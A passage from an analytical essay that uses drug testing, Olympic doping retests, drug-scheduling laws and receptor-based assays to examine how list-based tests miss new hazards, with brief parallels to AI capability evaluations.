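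These experiments are also limited to items that somebody has already identified, and a larger sample would not change that. A toxicologist needs the pure drug before adding it to clean urine. AV-Comparatives needs to know that a file is malicious before it can count a miss. The large malware collections take their labels from antivirus products, and EMBER2024 counts a file as harmless if no product flags it in a repeat scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The Flame malware went undetected for at least two years. If a classifier correctly flagged a program that had gone undetected like this, the benchmark would record a false positive.

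## Real samples tested twice: fixed panels against wider searches

Samples from real patients and athletes avoid one weakness of laboratory experiments, because they contain whatever people took, in the proportions they took it. A laboratory can test them with a fixed panel, then again with a wider search or a better test, and count what the first test missed. The count depends on whose samples the laboratory chose to retest, and the second test will have gaps too.

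### Hospital samples

Wider searches look most impressive in individual cases. Aquino describes a man who collapsed at work without a pulse after smoking a drug a friend had bought online. His urine screen was positive only for amphetamines and cannabis. Kara Lynch's laboratory in San Francisco then tested his samples with a high-resolution mass spectrometer and found a very potent opioid in his urine but not in his blood. If the hospital had sent only blood, the wider search would have missed the opioid too.

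Lynch's laboratory takes the hardest poisonings from hospitals across the region, so its cases don't show how often an ordinary panel fails. She and her colleagues made a fairer comparison by running 100 urine samples through both a targeted mass spectrometry method and their high-resolution one. The samples yielded 562 confirmed drug findings, of which both methods detected 469. Based on Aquino's other figures, the targeted method must have detected about 530 and the high-resolution method about 500, so the high-resolution method added about 31 findings and missed 62. For most of those 62, the instrument registered the molecule's mass but didn't record the fragments needed to identify it. A laboratory that replaced the targeted method with the high-resolution one would have lost more findings than it gained, although fewer of its identifications would have been wrong. These figures include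 familiar drugs, so they don't show which method is better at finding new ones.

*Biochip array technology for new psychoactive substances detection in biological samples* (Deville, Bailly and colleagues, 2022) tested 80 leftover blood and urine samples from emergency patients in Liège, Belgium, whom doctors suspected of having taken drugs or medicines. The study used a set of immunoassays made specially for NPS, then a high-resolution mass spectrometer with a large library. The only NPS the mass spectrometer found that a prescribed medicine could not explain was ketamine, in one sample.

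This is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the researchers had picked 80 patients at random, finding none with a new drug would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. But they chose some of the blood samples for containing common drugs that might cause false positives. The wider search was also less sensitive than the immunoassays for some potent opioids. Six urine samples tested positive for fentanyl-type drugs, but the mass spectrometer did not confirm the results. Deville and colleagues could not rule out that some of these positives were real, although nothing in the patients' files suggested it.

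A much larger Italian study also found few new drugs. Calvetti, Salomone and colleagues, in *Are the NPS commonly used?*, tested 847 hair samples for 115 substances. The samples came from people in drug treatment or applying to get their driving licences back, and about 71 (8.4%) were positive. Of these, 56 contained ketamine, an anaesthetic that doctors have used for decades, so fewer than 2% of all the samples were positive only for other drugs. The researchers noticed that this didn't fit with the quantities of NPS that police seize in Italy or that others detect in wastewater there. Hair tests can miss occasional use, and potent drugs leave only traces in hair. The 115 substances also may not have included what these people were taking.

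### When two tests disagree

A laboratory can discover that its list is out of date by counting how often its two standard tests contradict each other, without searching every sample more widely. Bennett's *Can immunoassays help detect novel psychoactive substances?*, a short article for the Academy of Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, describes a laboratory where urine samples kept screening positive for benzodiazepines and then testing negative by mass spectrometry. The discrepancy reached 49%, more than ordinary false positives could explain. The mass spectrometry test looked only for listed drugs, so the staff suspected that it was missing new benzodiazepines.

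They used drug seizure records and reports on emerging substances to choose four, and added these and their breakdown products to the confirmation test. Then they retested six months' worth of samples that had screened positive and confirmed negative. Agreement between the two tests rose from 0% to 95.8%. It started at 0% because the laboratory retested only samples on which the tests had disagreed. The four additions explained about 23 of every 24 of these samples. Any one of them, viewed alone, might reasonably have been called a false positive, and only the rate gave reason to doubt that.

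The rate has to be compared with a normal one, though. In Liège, 18 urine samples triggered the tests for piperazines, a family of stimulants, and ordinary medicines accounted for 17 of them. Another six triggered a test for a synthetic cannabinoid, which mass spectrometry did not confirm in any of them. The quality controls for that test were also reading high, so the test was probably at fault. Disagreement is a reason to investigate, but the cause may be a new drug, an old medicine or a badly calibrated instrument. The method also needs the first test to react, because a drug that neither test detects produces two matching negative results.

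AI developers could similarly count how often a benchmark and an expert assessment of the same ability give conflicting results. OpenAI had one such conflict before the GPT-4o update, when testers felt uneasy about a model with good scores. A single conflict is easy to dismiss, but a developer that recorded all of them would notice if they became more common.

Once a laboratory knows what it missed, it can sometimes look for earlier cases without retesting the samples. *Post‐Mortem Identification and Toxicological Findings of Fluetonitazepyne and Isotonitazepyne* describes how Finnish toxicologists did this after police told them about a suspected new opioid linked to a death. They added the drug to their database and searched the stored test data from every death investigation of the previous two months.

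### Retesting Olympic samples

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept the samples themselves from every Summer Games since 2004, so that laboratories can retest them when methods improve. The figures for Beijing come from IOC (2017) and from IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2020). The International Testing Agency (ITA) took over the retests in 2018, and its *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) gives the final results for London.

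| Games | Tests at the Games | Violations found then | Samples retested | Violations found by retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | About 4,800 | 7 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | About 5,000 | 9 | 2,727 | 73 |

The IOC's counts for the Games themselves leave out cases that other sports authorities handled, but the difference is still very large.

Few of the retest detections were of new drugs. In *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues counted 191 detections from retests of 142 athletes at the Athens, Beijing and London Olympics. Two steroids that testers had known for decades accounted for 150 of these, and other steroids for 21. The remaining 20 were of other drugs, some of them also old, so new drugs made up at most about a tenth of the total. In weightlifting, the same two steroids accounted for 58 of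 61 violations, according to *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021).

The laboratories had learned to detect breakdown products that stay in urine long after a steroid's other traces have gone. The athletes had stopped taking the drugs early enough to pass the original tests but not the later ones. So most of these misses involved drugs already on the list, which the original tests were not sensitive enough to detect.

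The retests that found most of the violations can't show whether new drugs were rare. They looked for breakdown products of known steroids, so they would have missed an unidentified designer steroid, just as the original tests did.

In the first retest, six months after Beijing, testers did look for a new drug, CERA. It is a long-acting version of EPO, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The World Anti-Doping Agency, the drug industry and a laboratory in Lausanne had worked on a test before CERA reached the market, because they expected athletes to misuse it. The IOC sanctioned five athletes after this retest. Testers can evidently prepare for a new drug if its maker helps them, but the makers of designer steroids have no reason to help.

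More sensitive tests also produced findings that were hard to interpret. According to Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* (2018), the Beijing retests found clenbuterol, a banned drug that farmers in some countries give to livestock, in athletes from several sports. The levels were so low that the drug could have come from contaminated meat, and the IOC treated the athletes as innocent.

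Retesting is slow, partly by design. Each test uses up some urine, so the IOC prefers to wait until a new method exists or the legal time limit approaches. That limit was eight years for these Games and is now ten. When a retest affected a medal, the announcement came an average of 6.8 years after the Games. It isn't clear that the prospect of retesting deters many athletes. Retests had already caught two Beijing medallists by 2009, yet 28 medallists from London later failed retests.

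An AI developer that keeps its old models can retest them as often as it likes without using them up. It could cheaply run a benchmark for a newly discovered ability, such as cryptanalysis, on last year's models to find out when the ability appeared and how long the earlier tests had missed it. But unlike the IOC, which can withdraw a medal, the developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

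### Asking the athletes

Retesting finds only the drugs that a laboratory has since learned to measure, but athletes can report whatever they took in a survey. In 2011, researchers working for the World Anti-Doping Agency surveyed 2,167 athletes at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) estimated that 43.6% of the athletes in Daegu and 57.1% of those in Doha had knowingly doped in the previous year. According to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, 0.5% of biological tests in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha were positive.

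The survey kept the researchers from knowing which question each athlete had answered. Athletes thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If it fell on one of the first ten days of a month, they answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered whether they themselves had doped. Suppose 457 of 1,000 athletes answer yes. About 333 will have answered the birthday question, and half of those, about 167, will have said yes. The other 290 yes answers must have come from the 667 athletes who answered the doping question, so about 43% of them had doped.

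This works only if athletes follow the instructions. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) doubted that enough of them had, and published results from a second survey method used at the same two events. Athletes were shown five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. The estimates were much lower, at 21.2% for Daegu and 10.6% for Doha. The researchers also noted that most similar surveys of elite athletes had produced figures between 0 and 25%, and warned against assuming that the higher estimate is more accurate.

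Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the second method had also estimated that under 9% of athletes in Doha took dietary supplements, whereas other research suggests the figure is about 70%. Athletes had to keep a running total in their heads and may have lost count. After allowing for this, Ulrich's team obtained doping estimates of 36.7% and 39.9% from the same answers. They describe their original survey as evidence that at least 30% of athletes in Daegu and 45% in Doha had doped.

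The supplement question is good evidence against the lowest estimates. It also suggests that athletes in the original survey were not tapping yes or no at random. Random answers would push any estimate towards 50%, which is close to the published doping figures, but that survey put supplement use in Doha at 70%, about the level expected. Still, people who answer honestly about vitamins may not do so about doping, and the dispute continues. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, a meta-analysis of similar surveys, estimates past-year doping at 14.1% among competitive athletes in samples covering several sports. It also reports that, on average, nearly 29% of respondents did not follow the instructions.

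For Daegu, even the bottom of the lower estimate's margin of error, 9.7%, is about 19 times the share of positive tests. For Doha, the second method's margin of error runs from 1.8% to 19.4%, which includes the 3.6% that tested positive, so that method alone does not establish a gap between doping and positive tests.

These gaps aren't false negative rates, because the survey asked about a whole year, while a test detects only what is still in the body. An athlete who had stopped months earlier could truthfully admit to doping and still correctly test negative. The survey also didn't ask which drugs the athletes had used, so it can't show whether the tests missed a drug because it was unlisted or because they weren't sensitive enough to detect it.

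### Who gets tested again

The London retests show how much the choice of samples can change the rate of violations found. The IOC sensibly started with the athletes it most suspected. Its figures show that by November 2017, 584 samples selected by risk had led to 44 cases, or 7.5%. At that rate, all 5,000 tests from the Games would have produced about 375 violations. The programme then retested more than 2,100 further samples and ended with 73 violations in total, so these produced no more than 29, or about 1.4%.

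Emergency departments select patients too. In *Clinical characteristics in new psychoactive substance users*, a study from Taipei, doctors ordered a test for 110 drugs when patients were confused or violent, had a first unexplained seizure, or met one of several other criteria. Mildly affected patients might not have qualified. For *Comparison of Laboratory Confirmed Drugs in Acute Recreational Drug Toxicity Presentations*, researchers in London collected leftover blood from a convenience sample of 1,000 emergency visits, but excluded patients who seemed to have had only alcohol. The study would have missed any of those patients who had taken a new sedative.

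To learn how often a panel misses drugs, a laboratory would have to choose negative samples at random and search them as thoroughly as it searches suspicious ones. If it examined 300 and found an unlisted drug in six, it could estimate that about 2% of its negatives contain unlisted drugs that the wider search can identify. AI developers release too few models to sample them this way. They could instead choose areas of ability at random and examine a cleared model in each, but someone would first have to list the areas.

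## What happened when lists were widened to whole classes

Since the 1980s, legislators have been trying to write drug laws that cover substances nobody has made yet. Laboratories in many countries report the drugs they find to national and international agencies, so researchers can track how the market changed after each change in the law. These reports are much better evidence of which drugs appeared than of why, because there is no comparable market where the law stayed the same.

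### The rate at which new drugs appear

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects reports from around the world. According to its *World Drug Report 2026* (2026), 755 NPS were on the market in 2024, including 118 that were new that year. UNODC's earlier *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025), published nine months after the year ended, gave only 688, including 101 new ones. Counts for recent years therefore tend to be too low. The number of new substances also varies from year to year, and 2022 had the fewest in a decade.

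European countries reported 50 new substances in 2025, and the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 by the end of the year, according to its *European Drug Report 2026*. Many of these are rare or have disappeared. About 400 turned up in seizures in 2024, and five of them made up almost 90% of the weight seized. UNODC (2026) estimates that a new substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average.

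Weight is a poor guide to danger, so this does not mean that a laboratory can test for the five common drugs and ignore the rest. Synthetic opioids accounted for only 35.5 kilograms of the roughly 55 tonnes of NPS that European countries reported, less than a tenth of 1%, but some are so potent that a tiny amount makes a dose.

### From a first finding to an alert

The European Union has run an early warning system for new drugs since 1997. *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)*, published by the EMCDDA (now the EUDA), describes how it works. Most new drugs are first detected when police or customs officers seize something and a forensic laboratory identifies it. The country's warning system then sends the agency the chemical data and the circumstances of the find. The agency checks the scientific literature and, if the substance is new, formally notifies every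 country in the network. A pure reference sample is often unavailable at this stage, but the laboratory's measurements partly make up for that, so other laboratories can start looking for the drug.

After the notification, the agency watches for signs of harm. It can issue a public health alert and write an initial report, which the European Commission uses to decide whether to request a full risk assessment. The Commission may then ban the drug.

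These later steps can be slow. Cychlorphine belongs to the orphines, a family of potent synthetic opioids. The agency notified the network about it on 24 February 2025, after a report from Sweden. More than 15 months later, EUDA (2026) listed it as under EU investigation, and by then countries had linked 18 deaths to orphines. In the United States, the White House drug policy office issued a notice about cychlorphine in April 2026, according to NDEWS (2026), an American early warning network. A laboratory can add a drug to its tests as soon as it receives the notification, without waiting for any of these decisions, but no notification goes out until some laboratory has identified the drug.

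### Names, classes and effects

Legislators can list drugs by name, by structural class or by effect, and some rules combine these. The choice determines what somebody has to prove about a new drug.

| Type of rule | Example | What somebody has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Name | UN drug treaties | The drug is the one named |
| Class of structure | China's control of nitazenes | The molecule fits a written description |
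| Structure and effect | US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 | The structure is "substantially similar" to that of a tightly controlled drug, and so is the actual, claimed or intended effect |
| Structure or effect | Clause in sport's Prohibited List | Either one is similar to that of a listed drug |
| Effect | UK Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | The drug acts on the central nervous system in a way that alters mental functioning or emotions, and no exemption applies |
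| Lack of approval | Sport's category for unapproved substances | No health authority currently approves the drug for treating people, and no other section of the list covers it |

A listing by name is the easiest to prove but covers only one drug. The UN placed two more nitazenes under international control in May 2026, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). By that February, laboratories had already reported 34 nitazenes, according to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026). Naming can also encourage close variants. DEA's *Heightened Threat* (2026) notes that new nitazenes tend to appear when the authorities put pressure on existing ones.

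A class rule describes the core of a molecule and the ways it may vary, so it covers members of the family that nobody has sold yet. Such rules are hard to write. In April 2026, Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs proposed two definitions to cover the orphines, and the wording had to be specific enough to exclude medicines with related structures (ACMD, 2026). The council also found that Germany's existing definition omitted one branch of the family, although a drug from that branch had already turned up in Britain. The title of a class can therefore hide gaps in what the class covers, as can a heading in an AI developer's framework.

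In 2011 the World Anti-Doping Agency added a category that covers drugs that lack approval, so nobody has to predict what the next designer steroid will look like. The British Act similarly covers any psychoactive substance outside a short list of exemptions, which include alcohol, caffeine and medicines.

AI developers' lists also mix these types. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns known threats, while its cybersecurity category is more like a class. The duty in the European Code of Practice to look for other risks depends on the harm that might result.

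### Proving similarity or effect

The American Analogue Act has been hard to apply because chemists have no agreed measure of when two molecules are "substantially" similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one drug, after chemists, including some who worked for the government, disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. The DEA listed that drug by name the following year. Other courts have upheld the Act, but a jury's decision on similarity applies only to the case before it, so prosecutors may have to prove the same point again in later cases.

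Prosecutors also have to prove what the seller knew. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned a man who sold "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have known either that the law controlled the substance or what features made it an analogue. It is less reasonable to assume that people know what a rule covers when the rule is broad.

The British Act avoids comparisons between molecules, but prosecutors still have to prove a drug's effect. Most new drugs have never been studied in people, so prosecutors rely on experts and on laboratory tests of how a drug acts on receptors. The Act's exemption for medicines also caused difficulties. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in August 2017 because the gas is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled later that year that canisters sold for recreation were not exempt. In 2023 the government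 nevertheless listed nitrous oxide by name under the older Misuse of Drugs Act.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that shops had largely stopped selling new drugs openly and fewer people in the general population were using them. It also found that street dealers had taken over some of the supply and new substances were still appearing. The review compared the periods before and after the Act, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement the Act caused. Britain also banned many more synthetic cannabinoids as a class in December 2016, seven months after the Act took effect.

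The orphines are a more recent test of the Act. The ACMD says the Act covered them from the start because they are potent psychoactive substances. Even so, more than 15 people in England have died since spring 2025 in cases involving orphines. The ACMD asked the government to urgently list seven of them by name under the older law and to add the council's two class definitions, partly because that law carries much heavier penalties.

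The council also noticed that if the government used a temporary order to control these drugs more quickly, possessing them in prison would stop being an offence until a permanent ban replaced the order. This is because the offence falls under the 2016 Act, which excludes anything the older law regulates. Adding a drug to one list can therefore weaken the controls under another if nobody checks how the two interact.

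Sports authorities have had less trouble enforcing their broad clauses because they don't need a jury and, for most drugs, don't have to show what the athlete knew. But the British and American laws did apply to new drugs before laboratories had tests for them, as did the clause that covered THG.

### Fentanyls, nitazenes and orphines

The best-known case of one drug family replacing another comes from synthetic opioids. The DEA temporarily banned all fentanyl analogs in 2018, and China, the source of much of the supply, controlled them as a class in 2019. Laboratories first reported a modern nitazene that year. *Detection of Nitazenes*, a study of deaths in the Australian state of Victoria, says only that the class bans "have been associated with" the arrival of other new opioids. Green (2026), in *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*, quotes a stronger view from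 David Zhu, a drug supply researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, who thinks the American ban created a vacuum that nitazenes filled.

Nitazenes took several years to spread. An American monitoring programme detected them in 11 blood, urine or similar specimens in 2019 and in 113 in 2024 (Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal and geographical patterns of nitazene detections in drug samples and biospecimens*). Police in Estonia first seized a nitazene in October 2019, but nitazenes became the country's predominant new opioids only from 2022, according to *The nitazene epidemic in Estonia*. In Britain, the National Crime Agency linked 333 deaths to nitazenes in 2024. The true number may be higher, because these drugs break down in blood after death. King's College London's *UK's growing synthetic opioid problem* describes animal experiments in which, on average, only 14% of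 the drug was left by the time a test would realistically be done.

Governments then widened their lists again. Britain controlled nitazenes as a class in January 2025, and China did the same on 1 July (UNODC, *China*, 2025). UNODC's *The emerging threat of cychlorphine* (2026) reports that orphine detections increased after China's measure. In American forensic laboratories, nitazene reports almost halved in 2025, while orphine reports rose from 17 to 165 (Moens, *Beyond Nitazenes*, 2026). By November 2026, Tennessee officials had counted 71 deaths involving orphines. China controlled orphines as a class from 1 October 2026 (Xinhua, *China tightens control over orphine-related substances*, 2026).

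### Whether the bans caused the replacements

Orphines were already on the market before the July 2025 ban, so the ban cannot have caused their first appearance. Laboratories reported the first one, brorphine, in 2019, the same year as the first modern nitazene. The UN listed brorphine by name in 2022, and the number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). That alert, from May 2025, also lists several relatives that laboratories had reported since 2024. The EUDA added three orphines to its list in 2025, all before July. European countries had reported more than 5 kilograms of orphine powder in 2024, compared with the 7 kilograms of nitazene powder they seized that year.

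A ban could still have helped a minor drug become common. Sellers may also have anticipated the ban, because China had listed ten nitazenes by name in 2024 and Britain had announced its class rule before it took effect. The law could therefore have influenced even a drug that appeared before the ban, but allowing for this makes the influence harder to test, since almost any date can then count as a response to some ban.

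The American figures also do not fit the July ban neatly. The ban applied only to the second half of 2025. If nitazene reports had continued at their 2024 rate until the end of June, they would have had to fall almost to zero at once to halve the total for the year. More likely, the decline began earlier, perhaps after China's 2024 listing, or some 2025 reports had not yet come in. Moens notes that local regulations and initiatives may also have contributed.

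The shift may have other causes. The United States made its class ban on fentanyl analogs permanent in July 2025, the same month as China's nitazene ban, and Green points out that investigators first linked orphines to American overdose deaths that same month. UNODC connects the turn to synthetic opioids with Afghanistan's 2022 ban on growing opium poppies, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). That may partly explain the shift in Europe, but the EUDA finds the heroin market there resilient, partly because traffickers hold large stocks of Afghan opium.

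Some of the increase in orphines may also have come from laboratories looking harder, since a drug can seem to arrive suddenly when laboratories add it to their lists. CFSRE's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), an alert from an American forensic research centre, attributes the decline in nitazenes and the rise of orphines to China's ban, but also notes that reference samples for orphines had become easier to obtain. It reports that the centre then searched stored data from death investigations in 2024 and 2025 and found more than 200 apparent detections of orphines.

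Even so, drugs outside the controlled group spread after each of the controls on fentanyls, brorphine and nitazenes, and makers have an obvious motive to switch. The bans probably sped up replacement and influenced which drugs became common, but the evidence does not show by how much. Comparing countries with different laws doesn't help much, because many of them share the same suppliers. The United States had listed nitazenes only by name, according to Federal Register (2026), yet its nitazene reports fell too. Laws may matter more where a drug is made than where it is bought.

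### What the controls did to the drugs they listed

The listed drugs became less common in several places, though critics of class bans tend to emphasise the replacements. Nitazene reports fell from 761 in 2024 to 188 in 2025 in Ohio, and from 190 to 85 in Florida. Together, that is a drop of 678 in two states, while orphine reports rose by only 148 nationwide. Even if laboratories missed many orphines, there is no sign that orphines had replaced nitazenes one for one by the end of 2025. The EUDA also sees preliminary evidence that China's ban may substantially reduce the supply of nitazenes in Europe, where other opioids have already largely replaced fentanyl derivatives.

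The effect on overdoses as a whole was probably much smaller. UNC's *Nitazene Changes* reports that nitazenes were a tiny share of the American samples the university's laboratory tested. Fentanyl, which governments had controlled by name for decades, still causes most of the harm from synthetic opioids in North America, according to UNODC's *The threat of nitazenes and orphines*. Class bans are meant to stop new variants, and their success at that is little evidence of whether they can remove an established drug.

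Class-wide bans haven't stopped every new variant. European countries formally reported three nitazenes in 2025, two of them in September and October, after China's ban. One of those two, protodesnitazene, had reached nine countries on five continents by August 2026. Laboratories outside Europe had already found it early in 2025, so some of its spread may come from stock made before the ban.

Class bans can also cause existing tests to miss more drugs. If an old immunoassay happens to detect a banned family, such as the fentanyl analogs, the ban can push makers to a family the test doesn't detect.

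China's control of the orphines is a chance to test the usual explanation with a prediction. If class bans work as both their supporters and their critics believe, orphine reports should fall during 2027 and opioids from another family should become more common. Peter Reuter, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, told Moens he saw "no particular reason to think that it will stabilise". Laboratories may already have the next family in their stored data, as they did with the orphines.

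## Tests that look for effects or anomalies instead of listed items

Britain's 2016 Act bans drugs by their effect, but laboratories mostly recognise them by their structure, so a seller can break the law with a substance that no laboratory has a test for. Toxicologists, sports authorities and computer security companies have tried to close gaps like this with tests that don't depend on a list of known items, or that at least let them choose the list later.

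Researchers judge these tests mainly by their sensitivity, the share of hazardous samples they flag, and their specificity, the share of harmless samples they don't flag. A test with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of harmless samples.

### Recording now and searching later

Untargeted high-resolution mass spectrometry starts by weighing the molecules in a sample very precisely. Aquino gives the example of an epilepsy medicine, an antihistamine and a designer drug that all have a mass of 255 to the nearest whole number. A high-resolution instrument can distinguish them because their exact masses differ. The instrument then selects the strongest signals, perhaps the top twenty at any moment, breaks up those molecules and weighs the fragments. The laboratory keeps the whole recording, searches it for known drugs, and can search again years later for drugs it has learned about since.

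In Kara Lynch's comparison of this method with a targeted one, the high-resolution instrument had a sensitivity of about 89%. This is probably an overestimate because, judging by the figures, the confirmed findings include only drugs that at least one of the two instruments detected. The comparison has no specificity figure, but 97% of the high-resolution instrument's identifications proved correct, compared with 89% of the targeted instrument's.

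An "untargeted" recording is less complete than its name suggests. For most of the drugs it missed, the high-resolution instrument had recorded a mass but no fragments, and Lynch's team later identified five more compounds by recording fragments in a different way. The team also compared the lowest concentrations of 169 compounds that the high-resolution and targeted instruments could detect. The limits were the same for 76 compounds, lower on the targeted instrument for 60, and lower on the high-resolution one for 33. The differences were usually only 5 or 10 nanograms per millilitre, which Lynch considered minimal. They could still matter for a very potent drug, since the patient poisoned by a mislabelled sedative tablet had only about 5 nanograms per millilitre in his urine.

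Validation studies of untargeted methods, like laboratory tests of immunoassays, rely on known drugs. *Screening for Forensically Relevant Drugs Using Data-Independent High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* (Bates, Helm and Barkholtz, 2024) evaluated its method on 35 known drugs. It is reasonable to expect the method to perform similarly on similar unlisted molecules, but this is an inference.

The stored recording is the method's main advantage. *Targeted and untargeted detection of fentanyl analogues and their metabolites in hair* points out that some hair samples are only large enough for one analysis, so a laboratory that later wants to look for a new opioid has to use the old data. However, Pan, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Strategy for Efficient Retrospective Data Analyses for Designer Benzodiazepines*, explain that rechecking large numbers of old cases had been too laborious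 for routine use. They developed a faster procedure and applied it to stored data on blood from drivers suspected of taking drugs.

Laboratories also need a pure sample to confirm what they find. Lynch puts the price at about $500 per substance, so samples of all 1,050 substances that the EUDA was monitoring at the end of 2025 would cost about $525,000. Her laboratory buys a sample only when a patient seems to have taken the drug. Software can suggest structures for an unknown molecule from its fragments, but *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* describes these suggestions as hypotheses that still need checking by the usual methods.

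### Predicting the next drugs

Another approach is to predict new drugs and list them before anyone sells them. Skinnider and colleagues (2021) trained a program on known designer drugs and used it to generate 8.9 million possible future ones. According to Scientific American's *How AI Could Prevent the Development of New Illicit Drugs*, the predictions included 93% of 189 substances later added to an international database.

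That is impressive coverage for a list made in advance, but the list is enormous. About 176 of its molecules, or one in 50,000, had turned up when the researchers checked. The list is therefore more useful for suggesting what an unexplained signal might be than for predicting which drug will appear next. It also contains no information about the drugs' effects on people.

Alex Krotulski, who manages an American drug-monitoring programme, says in the same article that the software may struggle to predict radically different structures, such as the nitazenes that appeared after the fentanyls. The 93% doesn't rule this out, because most of the 189 substances may have been small variations on older ones. If so, the software would have failed on the few that laboratories were least prepared for. Access to the list is restricted because it could also help drug makers.

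### Cells that react to a drug's effect

Synthetic cannabinoids vary widely in structure but act on the same receptor, a protein on the surface of nerve cells. Annelies Cannaert, Christophe Stove and their colleagues in Belgium built a test around that shared effect. They grew cells that carry the receptor and attached half of a light-producing enzyme to the receptor. They attached the other half to a protein that binds to the receptor when a drug activates it. This binding brings the two halves together, and the cells glow. The laboratory puts an extract of a patient's blood on the cells and measures the light over time. Any molecule that activates the receptor strongly enough will produce a signal, even if no chemist has described it.

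*Development and implementation of a new psychoactive substances receptor activation assay* (Wille, Stove and colleagues, 2020) reports results for samples from patients treated for drug poisoning at a London hospital in 2016. The assay detected all 52 samples that contained a synthetic cannabinoid and gave false alarms on 7 of the 337 that did not.

A larger study, *Machine Learning to Assist in Large-Scale, Activity-Based Synthetic Cannabinoid Receptor Agonist Screening* (2022), tested serum from 968 emergency patients. The sensitivity was 94.6% and the specificity 98.5%. AACC's *New Machine Learning-Based Test Could Improve Detection of Synthetic Cannabinoids* (2022) reports that the test identified 141 of the 149 patients whose samples contained synthetic cannabinoids. It gave about 12 false positives among the other 819.

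Some of those 12 false positives may have been correct. The researchers counted a sample as positive only if high-resolution mass spectrometry found a synthetic cannabinoid in it. If the receptor test had detected a drug that mass spectrometry missed, the study would have recorded a false positive. A study that treats an existing test's results as correct can't show that a new test is better at finding unknown drugs, which is the main reason for wanting the new test.

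The test is quick, but interpreting it takes time. Two people looked at the light curve from each of nearly a thousand samples and discussed the doubtful ones with Stove, which took many hours. The team then trained a computer to do the same job in minutes. At one setting its sensitivity and specificity were both 94.0%, which means about 49 false alarms, compared with 12 for the human readers. AACC emphasised in its announcement that the computer could match the experts' sensitivity. In a podcast about the study, Stove and Janssens (2022) explained that when it did so, it produced too many false positives, each of which needs expensive confirmation by mass spectrometry. They still preferred to read the results themselves and did not consider the method ready for hospital laboratories.

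A positive result always needs confirmation, because the cells show that something activated the receptor but not what it was. The active ingredient of ordinary cannabis can also trigger the test at higher concentrations, according to *Activity-Based Detection of Cannabinoids in Serum and Plasma Samples*. Stove and Janssens therefore see the test as a first step that selects samples for mass spectrometry. Hospitals use immunoassays in the same way, but an immunoassay selects samples by the shape of the molecules in them.

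Testers also have to decide which effect to look for. Cells with the cannabinoid receptor would not react to an opioid, however dangerous, so the Belgian team made a second version with an opioid receptor. *Activity-Based Concept to Screen Biological Matrices for Opiates and (Synthetic) Opioids* (2018) reports results for 107 blood samples from people who had died. The researchers excluded eight samples from the evaluation because they contained a drug that blocked the receptor as well as synthetic opioids. The test detected opioids in 34 of the other 40 samples that contained them, or 85%, and correctly gave a negative result for 55 of the 59 samples without opioids. The researchers attribute most of the missed opioids to very low concentrations or inactive forms of a drug. If the eight excluded samples count as misses, the detection rate falls to 71%, which is the fairer figure for a laboratory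 that has to test whatever blood it receives.

Some AI evaluations also measure an effect. Evaluators can have novices attempt a task with and without a model and measure how much the model helped, without knowing which of its abilities helped. But they still have to choose the task, and a biology trial would not have revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in encryption.

### Comparing athletes with themselves

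The World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009. It records markers in an athlete's blood over months and years, and looks for changes that doping would explain. At first, a statistical model can compare the athlete's results only with other people's. With more samples, it gives more weight to the athlete's own history, and the range of expected values usually narrows. Suppose healthy men have between 13 and 17 grams of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per decilitre of blood. If one cyclist's readings have always been between 14.0 and 14.6, a reading of 16 is abnormal for him even though it is within the normal range for men.

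One marker, the OFF score, combines haemoglobin with the percentage of red blood cells that are newly formed. The formula is

OFF score = 10 × haemoglobin − 60 × √(percentage of new cells).

A cyclist with 15 grams of haemoglobin and 1% new cells has a score of 150 − 60 = 90. When someone stops taking EPO, haemoglobin stays high for a while but the body makes fewer new cells. If the readings become 16 grams and 0.36%, the score rises to 160 − 36 = 124. The passport can show this change after the drug has left the body.

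According to *Whispers in the Blood*, the model flags a result when a main marker crosses the athlete's individual 99% limit, and a panel of experts then reviews the whole record. This review is needed because unusual results are not rare among clean athletes. If 1% of a clean athlete's readings fall outside the limit by chance, ten samples carry a nearly 10% chance of at least one such reading. The experts also consider other explanations, such as altitude training. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* credits the passport with more than 180 rule violations, but describes such confounding factors as one of its main limitations.

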